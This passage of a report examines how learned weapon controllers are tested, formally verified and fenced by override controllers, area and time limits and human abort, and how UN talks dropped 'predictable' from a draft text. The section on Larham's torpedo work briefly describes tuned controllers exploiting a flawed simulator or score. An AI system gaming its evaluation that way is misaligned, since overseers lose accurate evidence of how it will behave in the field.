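The guidebook also leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later edition and autonomous systems to a separate volume. At the time of writing, the US armed services had published no standard for validating a machine learning model, so testers on one programme could accept evidence that testers on another would reject.

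Sparrow and colleagues had reached much the same view of the problem seven years earlier, but put more weight on looking inside the machine, because a failure on the range shows only that something went wrong. If a vehicle fails to brake, the sensor may have missed an obstacle, or the software may have detected it but misjudged its path, or predicted the path correctly but selected the wrong response. They want instruments that record each stage, because engineers who know which stage failed can better predict where it will fail again. This is easiest when the software has separate stages. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands may have no clear boundary between detecting an obstacle and selecting a response.

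The National Academies report that trials in controlled surroundings give over-optimistic results, while trials in the open can endanger bystanders, as accidents with driverless cars have shown. They also warn that testing a component alone may not show how it affects the whole system. For example, a network that finds 2 per cent more trucks but takes half a second longer could make a fast missile less accurate. They ask the Air Force for standard test data and better facilities, including ways to test systems in unfamiliar and unexpected conditions.

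The National Academies noted that companies make commercial software more reliable by releasing it, watching how it works for users, and correcting it quickly, and advised the Air Force to do the same where possible. This is reasonable advice for a translation program, but with a weapon that selects targets, some corrections would come after the weapon had killed the wrong people.

In 2023 they also expected advances in theory within a few years to let buyers insist on models with measured or mathematically limited uncertainty. In 2025 the Department of Defense still described a lack of predictive theory, though it too recommends mathematical proof as a supplement to tests. The three documents agree closely on what tests cannot do. They are not fully independent, since the guidebook cites later work by Tate, but none of them bases its argument on a single kind of weapon or a single failed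 trial.

### Fewer independent testers

All of this takes more people and more tests than the Pentagon used before. Since May 2025 it has instead cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees weapons trials under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. The armed services still test weapons with their own teams, but those teams belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

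Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

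The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in a report of 30 June 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the report's main figures. The GAO measured the cut to 30 from the 126 authorised civilian posts rather than the 82 civilians employed, which makes the cut look larger. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The whole department lost about 10 per cent of its civilian staff that year, as MeriTalk's *GAO* reports from a separate audit.

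The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the fall is not an exact measure of lost scrutiny. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told the GAO that they now had to cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, and pointed to a shortage of electronic warfare expertise.

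The GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. Its figures cover every kind of weapon, so they do not show how many people remain who can test a neural network.

Hegseth has defended the trade openly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." People can also die because a missile arrives two years late, and a shorter test may be sensible for a modest change to a proven weapon. The argument is weaker for learned targeting because a short test leaves many conditions untried, and soldiers and bystanders bear the unmeasured risk.

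In August 2026 members of Congress protested that DOT&E had removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. By then the office had lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use artificial intelligence to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since a list of conditions in which a seeker fails would help anyone trying to hide from it. Congress still receives the reports, but independent engineers can no longer easily check how many trials support a claim of reliability.

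## Proofs about learned controllers, and limits placed around them

Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a region. Engineers write down a property the software must have, such as "the drone never flies forward when an obstacle is dead ahead", and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the region violates it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as a program that either certifies the neural network or returns a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

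People can attempt proofs about a learned controller because a frozen network performs fixed arithmetic. If a proof isn't feasible, engineers can put limits around the learned software, such as a simpler controller that takes over near a boundary, or a person who can call the weapon off.

### A proof worked by hand

Many networks are built largely from an operation called ReLU. ReLU(z) means the larger of z and 0, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Take a tiny network with one input, d, and this output:

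output = ReLU(d) + ReLU(0.5 − d)

Suppose d can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and the engineers need the output to stay above 0.4. If they test d at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, they get outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. All three are high enough, but the engineers haven't checked the values in between.

The quickest method of proof bounds each part separately. ReLU(d) lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Since 0.5 − d lies between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(0.5 − d) lies between 0 and 0.3. Adding the bounds gives

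0.2 + 0 = 0.2 at least

0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 at most

These bounds are correct but too loose to show that the output stays above 0.4. The lower bound combines the value of ReLU(d) at d = 0.2 with a value of ReLU(0.5 − d) that occurs only when d is 0.5 or more, although no single d gives both values.

The engineers can fix this by splitting the range at 0.5, where ReLU(0.5 − d) reaches zero:

d from 0.2 to 0.5: output = d + (0.5 − d) = 0.5

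d from 0.5 to 0.6: output = d + 0, which lies between 0.5 and 0.6

The true range is therefore 0.5 to 0.6, and the property holds for every possible d.

The proof works because the engineers add the formulas before bounding them, which cancels the two d's. If they bounded each formula separately, the split would not be enough, since the bounds for d between 0.2 and 0.5 would still give 0.2 to 0.8. A verifier that cannot cancel the d's has to keep splitting the range. Its lower bound on a piece of width w is 0.5 − w, so it needs pieces narrower than 0.1, and four would cover the range from 0.2 to 0.5.

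In larger networks, the cutting soon produces too many boxes to check. Ten inputs that each need four pieces make 4^10, or about a million, boxes. Splitting by ReLU has the same problem, because each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and 300 of them could produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical verifiers first try bounds that are quick to compute, and split only where those bounds are inconclusive.

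### From one decision to a whole flight

The most mature methods in the survey check a single decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with a laser sensor that can go forward, left or right. Engineers take the sensor readings they expect when an obstacle is directly ahead and allow each to vary by the likely noise. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the policy won't choose "forward" for any reading in that range. The proof requires no model of the robot or its surroundings. But a policy can pass this check at every step and still crash the robot, because small errors add up over a long run.

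Multi-step verification models the policy and its surroundings together. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every state the system could reach after each step, and checks whether any of these sets touches an unsafe region. It has to round each set outwards to include every reachable state, and the rounding accumulates. If it widens the set of possible positions by 5 per cent at each step, a set that starts 10 metres wide will be about 115 metres wide after 50 steps and 1,300 after 100. By then the set probably touches an unsafe region, whether or not the real system would.

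These tools solve small problems. Marzari and colleagues compare them on small networks with tasks such as avoiding an aircraft collision, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated lunar module. Those comparisons concern noise in a single decision, and no standard test problems exist yet for whole runs. The field is active, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered tools in that year's contest, which had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems.

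Some newer methods map all the inputs for which a policy fails, which is more useful to a designer than a single counterexample. On one aircraft task in the survey, an exact map took an hour and three-quarters, while an approximate method found 90.8 per cent of the failing region in 13 seconds. On a harder task, rejoining another aircraft in flight, the same approximate method took 11 minutes and missed about a fifth of the failing region. The chance of failure in use depends on how often the aircraft enters that region, so it can't be read from the region's size alone.

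Weapons are likely to have several of the features that Marzari and colleagues list as unsolved problems for verification. A policy that remembers earlier frames is hard to verify because the verifier has to work out which memories could actually arise. Many verification tools rely on assumptions that do not hold for transformers, a newer type of network. Researchers do not yet know when checking each machine in a team separately is enough. Separate checks would have missed the problem with the two delivery drones that kept switching landing pads, since each worked properly alone.

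### Repairing a controller that fails its proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing learned controllers that cannot be certified. The controllers divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each, so the verifier does not have to bound a network's output. If a set of reachable states touches an unsafe region, the method searches backwards for a step at which a different action would have kept the system safe. It then changes the action in the relevant cells and runs the proof again.

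In one experiment, a simulated car steered safely past two obstacles in all 1,000 test runs. That record supports a claim of 99.7 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. The verifier still could not certify the controller, because its set of reachable states touched an unsafe region after three steps. The method then changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded.

Some of those cells covered situations that the test runs almost never reached. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the car could have hit something there or whether the verifier's rounding caused a false alarm. A failed proof is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a counterexample.

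A controller can be repaired without performing worse. In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five controllers, certified them as safe for an unlimited time and raised their average score from 2,434 to 3,861. In a docking task that took more than 850 steps, one controller had been safe in only 76 per cent of sampled runs from the starting region. Repairing it changed less than 0.001 per cent of its cells. Because the controller stays the same everywhere else, an old test that never entered a changed cell remains valid, which is not true after retraining.

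This is good evidence that a proof can find what 1,000 tests miss. But the experiments involved systems described by a few numbers, such as position and speed, and Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge. The guarantee also covers only the equations of motion that the verifier used, so the car can still crash if a real road is icier than those equations allow.

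For policies too complicated to certify, engineers can look for trouble in less rigorous ways. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, start many simulated runs from random places and record where they finish. Runs that collect away from the goal may reveal a trap, which a good average score can hide. They also derive a bound on how far two runs can drift apart:

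final gap ≤ e^(σT) × starting gap

where T is the number of steps and σ is the highest rate of separation in the region. If σ is 0.1 and T is 30, a gap of half a metre grows to at most about 10 metres. However, Nasir and Zenati estimate σ on a grid of points, so the bound could be wrong if the policy changes sharply between them.

### Why nobody can write "warship" in pixels

A proof needs a property that someone can write down. "Stay inside this region" is easy. For a square zone two kilometres wide, with x and y in metres, it is

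0 ≤ x ≤ 2,000 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2,000

No such formula exists for "this is a warship and not a ferry." The network receives a grid of brightness values, so someone would have to specify which grids show a warship, from every angle and distance, in every kind of light, and perhaps half hidden behind another ship. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats. If engineers could write the formula, they could put it in the weapon instead of the network.

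*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) already named the lack of precise specifications as the foremost challenge. Verifiers have improved a lot since, but according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), most research still focuses on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness. To prove local robustness, engineers show that small changes to one labelled picture, such as making any pixel up to 2 per cent brighter or darker, cannot change the network's answer.

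Such a proof covers an immense number of pictures, but all of them look almost identical to the original. It doesn't cover the same ship seen from the other side. It may not even show that the answer is right, because a network can classify a ferry as a warship and keep doing so when the pixels change slightly.

Researchers have found partial solutions to the problem. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model, software that draws what the camera would see from a given position in given conditions. Engineers can then state a property in terms of positions instead of pixels. They could in principle do the same for ship types, but the proof would cover only the ships and weather that the generative model can draw. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead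 calculates how much each pixel can change as objects move. It demonstrates this on three simple simulated tasks, including a pole on a cart and a pendulum.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes another approach, in which engineers assume that the vision system is accurate to within some limit and prove that the rest of the system is then safe. For a landing aircraft, they might assume that the camera's estimate of height is never wrong by more than two metres, but they still have to establish that limit by testing. The approach also suits distances better than identities, because a controller can allow for an error of two metres, but there is no similar margin for labelling a ferry a warship.

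Formal verification can therefore do much more to show how a weapon will fly than to show what it will attack.

### A simpler controller that can take over

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can let a simpler one override it, usually through a design called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this design as combining a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such overrides alongside testing and proof, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

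Suppose a learned policy flies a drone at 30 metres per second and must keep it from crossing a long, straight boundary. The safe controller does only one thing, which is to turn away from the boundary as tightly as it can. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of

30² ÷ 5 = 180 metres

A drone heading straight for the boundary therefore gets at most 180 metres closer before it turns back. If the monitor hands over control 180 metres from the boundary, the drone stays on its own side whatever the learned policy was doing. Anyone can check this on paper without knowing what is in the network.

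A corner needs more room. If the drone flies diagonally into the corner of a square zone, turning away from one edge takes it towards the other, and it gets closer to that edge by

180 + 180 ÷ √2 ≈ 307 metres

Both calculations ignore wind. A steady wind of 10 metres per second towards the straight boundary would carry the drone about 284 metres instead of 180, so it would cross the boundary by more than 100 metres even though the proof's mathematics is correct. Allowing for that wind, a one-second delay and a small navigation error might raise the margin to 350 metres. A strip that wide along every edge of the two-kilometre square would leave the learned policy free to use a square only 1,300 metres wide, or 42 per cent of the zone, and less once the corners are given their extra room.

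Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe this trade-off in general terms. The override can leave the learned controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the safe controller. They use several safe controllers and build the certified region to suit the situation, which gives the learned controller more freedom. Their design kept a robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

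If the monitor can measure the danger, an override of this kind stops flight errors whatever their cause, including strategies that nobody foresaw. It doesn't stop a strike on the wrong object inside the zone, because a drone diving at a bus has the same speed and position as one diving at a launcher in the same place.

The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If it gets position data from the same faulty receiver as the learned policy, both will be wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that extra copies of a component can share the same faults, which is common in learned software, and favours using different methods or sensors instead.

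The biggest difficulty for missiles is that the safe controller needs a safe action to take. A car can brake and a drone can circle, but a missile five seconds from impact will land somewhere. The safe controller can only change where it lands, and to do that safely it needs reliable information about which places are empty.

### A guarantee of arriving eventually

In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) developed an override for a different purpose, to ensure that a system reaches its goal. They assume that engineers already have a fallback controller that is slow but always reaches it. Their software, CALF-Wrapper, lets a learned policy act when the policy's estimate of its future score has risen by at least a set amount above the last recorded level. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, though the learned policy may still act with a probability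 that shrinks over time.

The guarantee follows from a limit on the estimate. If the estimate starts at −300, cannot go above 0, and has to rise by 50 each time, it can do so only six times. The random turns also run out, so the fallback eventually has permanent control and takes the system to the goal.

"Eventually" can be a long time. In the pendulum experiments, the estimate had to rise by only about 0.016 each time, so starting from −300 it could rise more than 19,000 times, but each run lasted 200 steps. The results show what happens when the fallback is used for too few of those steps.

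| Share of steps meant for the learned policy | Goal reached, pendulum with a poorly trained policy | Goal reached, robot with a well-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, unless its estimate rises | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 10% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 35% | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 50% | 72 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| 70% | 12 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The robot could collect treasure on its way to the goal. Between the last two settings, the number of runs that ended at the goal fell from 98 to 6, but the average score fell only from 34.3 to 34.0, so someone who looked only at the score would have missed the change.

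Malaniya and colleagues state that the method does not prevent a system from breaking other rules on the way to its goal. A weapon with the same guarantee could therefore fly over a town to reach the right area. At the most cautious setting, an underwater vehicle with a poorly trained policy reached its goal in all 100 runs. But its average penalty was 1,148, compared with 660 for the fallback alone, probably because it spent longer in a contaminated zone it was supposed to avoid.

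### Limits on area, time and target type

People can also restrict a weapon's task before launch, as they did for the ALMA drone in Sweden. An area limit can prevent more wrong strikes than its simplicity suggests, because it determines how many harmless objects the weapon meets. The earlier network that detected 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless vehicles was right only 19 per cent of the time when it flagged one of 200 vehicles. If the commander can confine the search to a valley with one launcher and five harmless vehicles, the figure is

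0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 5 × 0.02) ≈ 90 per cent

The network is the same in both cases. The limit stops strikes outside the valley and reduces the number inside it, but any of the five harmless vehicles can still be hit.

The weapon also needs an accurate estimate of its own position. The accelerometer error that put a missile 180 metres off after ten minutes without GPS would put it 720 metres off after twenty, so a fixed safety margin that is generous at the start of a search may be too small by the end. The map has to be accurate too. A protected zone drawn from the databases that still listed the school in Minab as a military site would not have covered the school.

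A time limit reduces exposure in a similar way. If a drone passes five harmless vehicles a minute and wrongly flags 2 per cent of them independently, its chance of at least one false alarm is

40 minutes, 200 vehicles: 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98 per cent

10 minutes, 50 vehicles: 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent

The shorter search is clearly better but still more likely than not to raise a false alarm. A time limit works best against changes after launch, such as a road that was empty at dawn but has school traffic by eight. It can't stop an error in the first minute. Designers can make the limit very dependable by giving the drone a small battery, since no software fault can keep it flying after the charge runs out.

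Area and time limits can also conflict with the rest of the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most override systems protect the vehicle, such as from a collision, but don't check whether a command leaves the mission achievable. The framework checks whether a car that obeys a command can still pass its checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and keep within its remaining budget. A drone could use a similar check to reject a search that would leave it too little charge to reach an empty place to crash.

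A restriction on target types works as an independent check only if it relies on something the weapon can measure separately from the network's label. A rule against attacking any ship shorter than 100 metres would protect most fishing boats, even if the network labelled every one a warship. It would not protect a 150-metre ferry, and an error in measuring length could expose a 90-metre one to attack.

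If the restriction is instead a list of labels, such as "launcher trucks only", the weapon relies on the network to apply it. The list prevents attacks on vehicles that the network correctly recognises as buses, but it adds no protection against wrong labels. If the network labels a combine harvester a launcher truck, the harvester passes the check.

### A person who can call it off

Human abort differs from the other limits because a person can respond to something that nobody specified in advance, such as children walking up to a truck. This requires a working link, enough time and a picture clear enough to show that something is wrong.

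The longer an operator waits for a clear picture of the target, the less time remains to act. If a missile flies at 250 metres per second and its camera covers 10 degrees with 640 pixels across, a six-metre truck four kilometres away is only about five pixels long, and the operator has 16 seconds before impact. At one kilometre the truck is 22 pixels long, which may be enough to tell a launcher from a lorry, but only four seconds remain. A missile that can accelerate sideways at 50 metres per second squared needs all four seconds to move its point of impact by 400 metres, so the operator would have no time to look, decide and press a button.

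A drone approaching at 30 metres per second covers the last kilometre in 33 seconds, so an operator has a real chance of stopping it. If ten drones attack at once, the operator has about three seconds for each.

Even with time to act and a link to the weapon, people can miss an error that looks normal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but their screen showed it as a missile. An operator watching the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab might have seen it fly exactly as planned. A decoy that fools the network may also fool a person looking through the same camera. Human abort is therefore most useful when the person has information that the weapon lacks, such as a call from a patrol near the target.

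If the link to the operator fails, a weapon that strikes unless someone stops it will go ahead, while one that needs approval will not strike. Requiring approval is safer, but much less attractive to an army that put software on board because the enemy keeps jamming the link. As a compromise, the operator can approve the strike before the link fails, but that decision cannot reflect anything that happens afterwards.

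### Homing logic that people can read

All these limits treat the learned controller as something engineers cannot inspect. Ron Larham, an engineer at BAE Systems, argued for making it easier to inspect. Writing about torpedoes in *Future Underwater Weapon Tactical/Homing Algorithm Optimisation Using Machine Learning* (2019), he called self-learning neural networks inappropriate for a weapon's tactics because the design team, the customer and the operators all need to understand how the weapon behaves.

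In a traditional torpedo design, engineers write separate tactics and the rules for choosing between them. Larham proposes keeping that structure and letting a computer tune only the numbers in it. For example, engineers might write the rule "if contact is lost for more than N seconds, start a new search", and the computer might find that 14 works best for N. An engineer can still read the rule, work out what the torpedo would do after 13 seconds or 15, and, after a failure, see which rule it followed.

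Readable logic can still be wrong. In a 2007 experiment, Larham compared a torpedo homing algorithm tuned by hand with one tuned by computer. The hand-tuned version did badly in one part of the engagement, and Larham could identify the cause, which was that it mishandled the torpedo's crossing of the target's axis. He admits that a more competent designer would have noticed this. The computer-tuned version did better even outside that part.

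Tuning by computer also brings back the risk of exploiting a flawed score or simulator. Larham warns against designing a weapon merely to "answer the exam question" set by the simulations in its contract, and wants it to behave sensibly when the target or surroundings differ from those in the contract. Tuning only 20 numbers in readable rules leaves less room for a strange strategy than training a million weights, but the tuner can still fit those 20 numbers to a simulator's mistakes.

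A stronger objection is that readable designs may perform worse. Larham cited a computer chess match in which the hand-built program Stockfish had just beaten Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself, by 50.5 points to 49.5. He concluded that hand-built designs were still competitive but took far more effort to improve. The comparison is weaker now because Stockfish's developers have since replaced its hand-written method of judging positions with a neural network. They kept its hand-written search, so people can still read the program's overall structure, but not the network inside it.

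A weapon could likewise use readable rules for searching, turning and giving up, and a network only for recognition. Engineers could then verify, or at least inspect, the rules that control most of its flight. They would still have to rely on testing to judge how well the network recognises warships, because nobody has written readable rules that do this dependably from camera images.

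## What law and military policy require of predictability

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, regulates what attackers may aim at and how much harm to civilians they may risk. No treaty requires engineers to be able to read a weapon's software. The main legal dispute about learned targeting is whether an attacker can obey the law of war with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

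### The argument from indiscriminate attacks

Critics of unpredictable weapons argue as follows:

1. An attacker must direct every attack at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
2. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot ensure this.
3. Nobody can anticipate what will trigger some weapons with learned targeting.
4. It is therefore unlawful to use those weapons.

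The duty to attack only military objectives is the least disputed part of the law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but neither claims a right to attack indiscriminately. Russia, which opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons, said in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

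Two other rules depend on foresight. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage expected. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to avoid such harm. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, a speaker from Utrecht University tells diplomats in Geneva that both rules presume an ability to foresee an attack's effects, although the law does not separately require predictability. The point is hard to dispute, since a commander cannot weigh harm she cannot estimate.

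It is less clear how much the user has to foresee. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The same is true of an anti-vehicle mine, which international law restricts but does not ban. If the argument required the user to know the exact target, it would rule out far more than learned weapons. A more defensible version requires her to know what kinds of objects can trigger a strike, and to have good reason to expect that any civilian harm will stay within lawful limits.

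Whether learned weapons fail that test depends on where and how an army uses them. A drone might find launcher trucks dependably in open desert, where its makers tested it, but a commander could not anticipate its effects in a town, where they had not. Lawyers distinguish a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, which nobody may use anywhere, from an indiscriminate attack with a weapon that has lawful uses. Few learned weapons would be indiscriminate by nature, because even an erratic one can do little harm to civilians over a stretch of sea that holds only warships. The argument therefore holds against particular uses of learned targeting, but it does not show that the technology is unlawful in general.

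### Whether a known error rate is enough

Defenders of learned weapons can reply that the law has never required certainty about each shot. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, with the usual bell-shaped spread in every direction. The share landing within r metres is

1 − 0.5^((r ÷ 50)²)

which for 150 metres gives 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8 per cent. About one shell in 500 will land farther away. The gunner cannot tell which one, but she can choose an aim point well clear of a clinic. Her attack can be lawful although the path of every shell is uncertain.

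This reply is correct in principle, and it shows that the critics' argument fails if "anticipate" means "predict each strike". But the gunner knows that her shots will cluster around a point she chose, and that her figures hold for the gun, shell and range she is using. The user of a learned weapon may not have equivalent knowledge.

A drone that searches an area of five kilometres by four covers 20 square kilometres, about 280 times the area of the gunner's 150-metre circle. It could strike anything there that its network mistakes for a launcher, and nobody has a map of those objects. A measured false-alarm rate can partly make up for the missing map. If the network wrongly flags one harmless vehicle in 4,000, and the commander expects 40 harmless vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 per cent. If snow raises the rate to one in 50, the chance is 55 per cent.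 A commander who relies on the 1 per cent figure in snow has not anticipated what the weapon will do, even though her figure comes from a measured rate.

Statistical predictability is therefore enough only if the figures come from conditions like those of the attack. This requirement is hard for learned recognition to meet, because test results give little evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the testers left out.

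### Comparison with weapons that already err

Another reply is that existing weapons also hit the wrong targets, as Patriot did in 2003, and that a learned weapon might do so less often. The United States has long argued more broadly that new technology can protect civilians. Its statement to the UN experts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), said that such technologies can help armies comply with humanitarian law, and that using those opportunities can matter as much as managing the risks.

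The rule on precautions strengthens this reply because it requires an attacker to choose, where feasible, the weapon likely to harm fewer civilians. If an army has shown that a learned seeker hits fewer bystanders than unguided rockets in a given kind of attack, the law may favour the seeker.

An army that claims a learned seeker makes fewer errors has to show this for the kind of attack it plans, because a lower error rate on a test range does not establish that the seeker is safer beside a village. The law also judges mistakes by what the attacker knew or ought to have found out. A pilot who bombs a civilian lorry after reasonable checks has made an error, whereas one who bombs vehicles without checking what they are has attacked indiscriminately, even if he happens to hit only tanks. An army that launches a learned weapon without measuring its errors is closer to the second pilot, even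 if the weapon performs well.

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that a commander could not fairly be held responsible for a robot that acted unforeseeably after she deployed it. Command responsibility applies only when a superior knew, or should have known, that subordinates would commit a crime.

That argument is persuasive if she trusted a thorough test record that proved misleading, but much less so if she launched the weapon over a town knowing that nobody had tested it in one. In that case she could have foreseen the danger, even though she could not have foreseen the particular strike. She also decided to launch it herself, so her liability need not rest on a rule about subordinates. It is harder to answer Human Rights Watch's other point, that the victims may have nobody to sue because American defence contractors generally have immunity for harm their products cause.

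### What a weapons reviewer needs to know

A commander about to attack has little time to examine a trained network, so states are supposed to do much of this work earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations group that some parties to the protocol have no review procedures, while some states outside it have effective ones.

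For an ordinary missile, a reviewer can get much of what she needs from the warhead's effects, the accuracy figures and a description of how the missile finds its target. For a learned seeker, "it recognises launcher trucks" is not enough to establish what will trigger a strike. The reviewer needs to know how often the network flags ambulances, buses and tractors as targets, and how those rates change with weather, terrain and viewing angle. She also needs to know what the developers left out of the training and test data, and what the weapon does when it encounters something unfamiliar. If the manufacturer will not provide this information, she cannot determine the circumstances in which using the weapon would be lawful.

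Her approval should then state conditions that a commander can follow, such as "lawful over open desert in daylight, with no more than 20 civilian vehicles expected in the search area". If she writes only "lawful", she leaves the hardest part of the judgement to an officer who has not seen the data.

The approval also applies to only one version of the network, and diplomats in Geneva disagreed about which later changes should lead to a new review. Drafts referred to changes with a "significant" or "substantial" impact on targeting, while Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to reviewers. The choice of adjective matters little without a way to measure the impact. Since a retrained network can score higher overall and still get worse at recognising buses at dusk, a reviewer has to see which answers changed as well as how many.

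### How the UN text gained and lost the word "predictable"

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

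The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already contained the core of the argument about indiscriminate attacks. It prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It required users to make the effects foreseeable by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also barred the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A frozen network would easily meet that last condition. The draft required legal reviews and realistic simulations but did not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable".

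The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 contained two provisions on predictability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 32 kept the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC said that together these provisions put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice, and it urged states to keep both.

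The two provisions overlap, but an army could satisfy paragraph 32 by sending an erratic drone only over empty ground, where its errors would harm nobody. Paragraph 39(c) would have required the army to deal with the erratic seeker itself, and would have applied before deployment, when developers can still change the design.

On 2 September the experts debated the clause, then numbered 40(c). Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported it. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such technology, called it "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user wants a reliable, predictable weapon. Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates, among others, had questioned what standard the clause set. Britain said that the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It suggested dropping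 "traceable", which in technical usage means that someone can reconstruct the data and decisions behind an output.

These doubts were reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and a clause without a qualifier would have been either impossible to meet or open to any interpretation. But the qualifier helps only a little, because "adequately predictable" does not specify who decides what is adequate.

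The next morning the chair presented a revised draft, from which he had removed "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript for that session, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed law or interpret them the same way, and said he had added clarification. United Nations records show that Chile called the omission a cause for concern that afternoon, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said it could see no reason for it. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions for all four terms, defining predictability as reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use".

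Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text of the group's report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The group officially adopted the report on 4 September, although the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

| Version | Effects that nobody can anticipate | Terms for the weapon's own behaviour |
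|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Use prohibited | None of the four |
| July 2026 | Use prohibited (paragraph 32) | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability |
| 3 September 2026 | Use prohibited | Predictable, reliable, traceable |
| As adopted | Paragraph 32 still in the draft on the last evening | None of the four |

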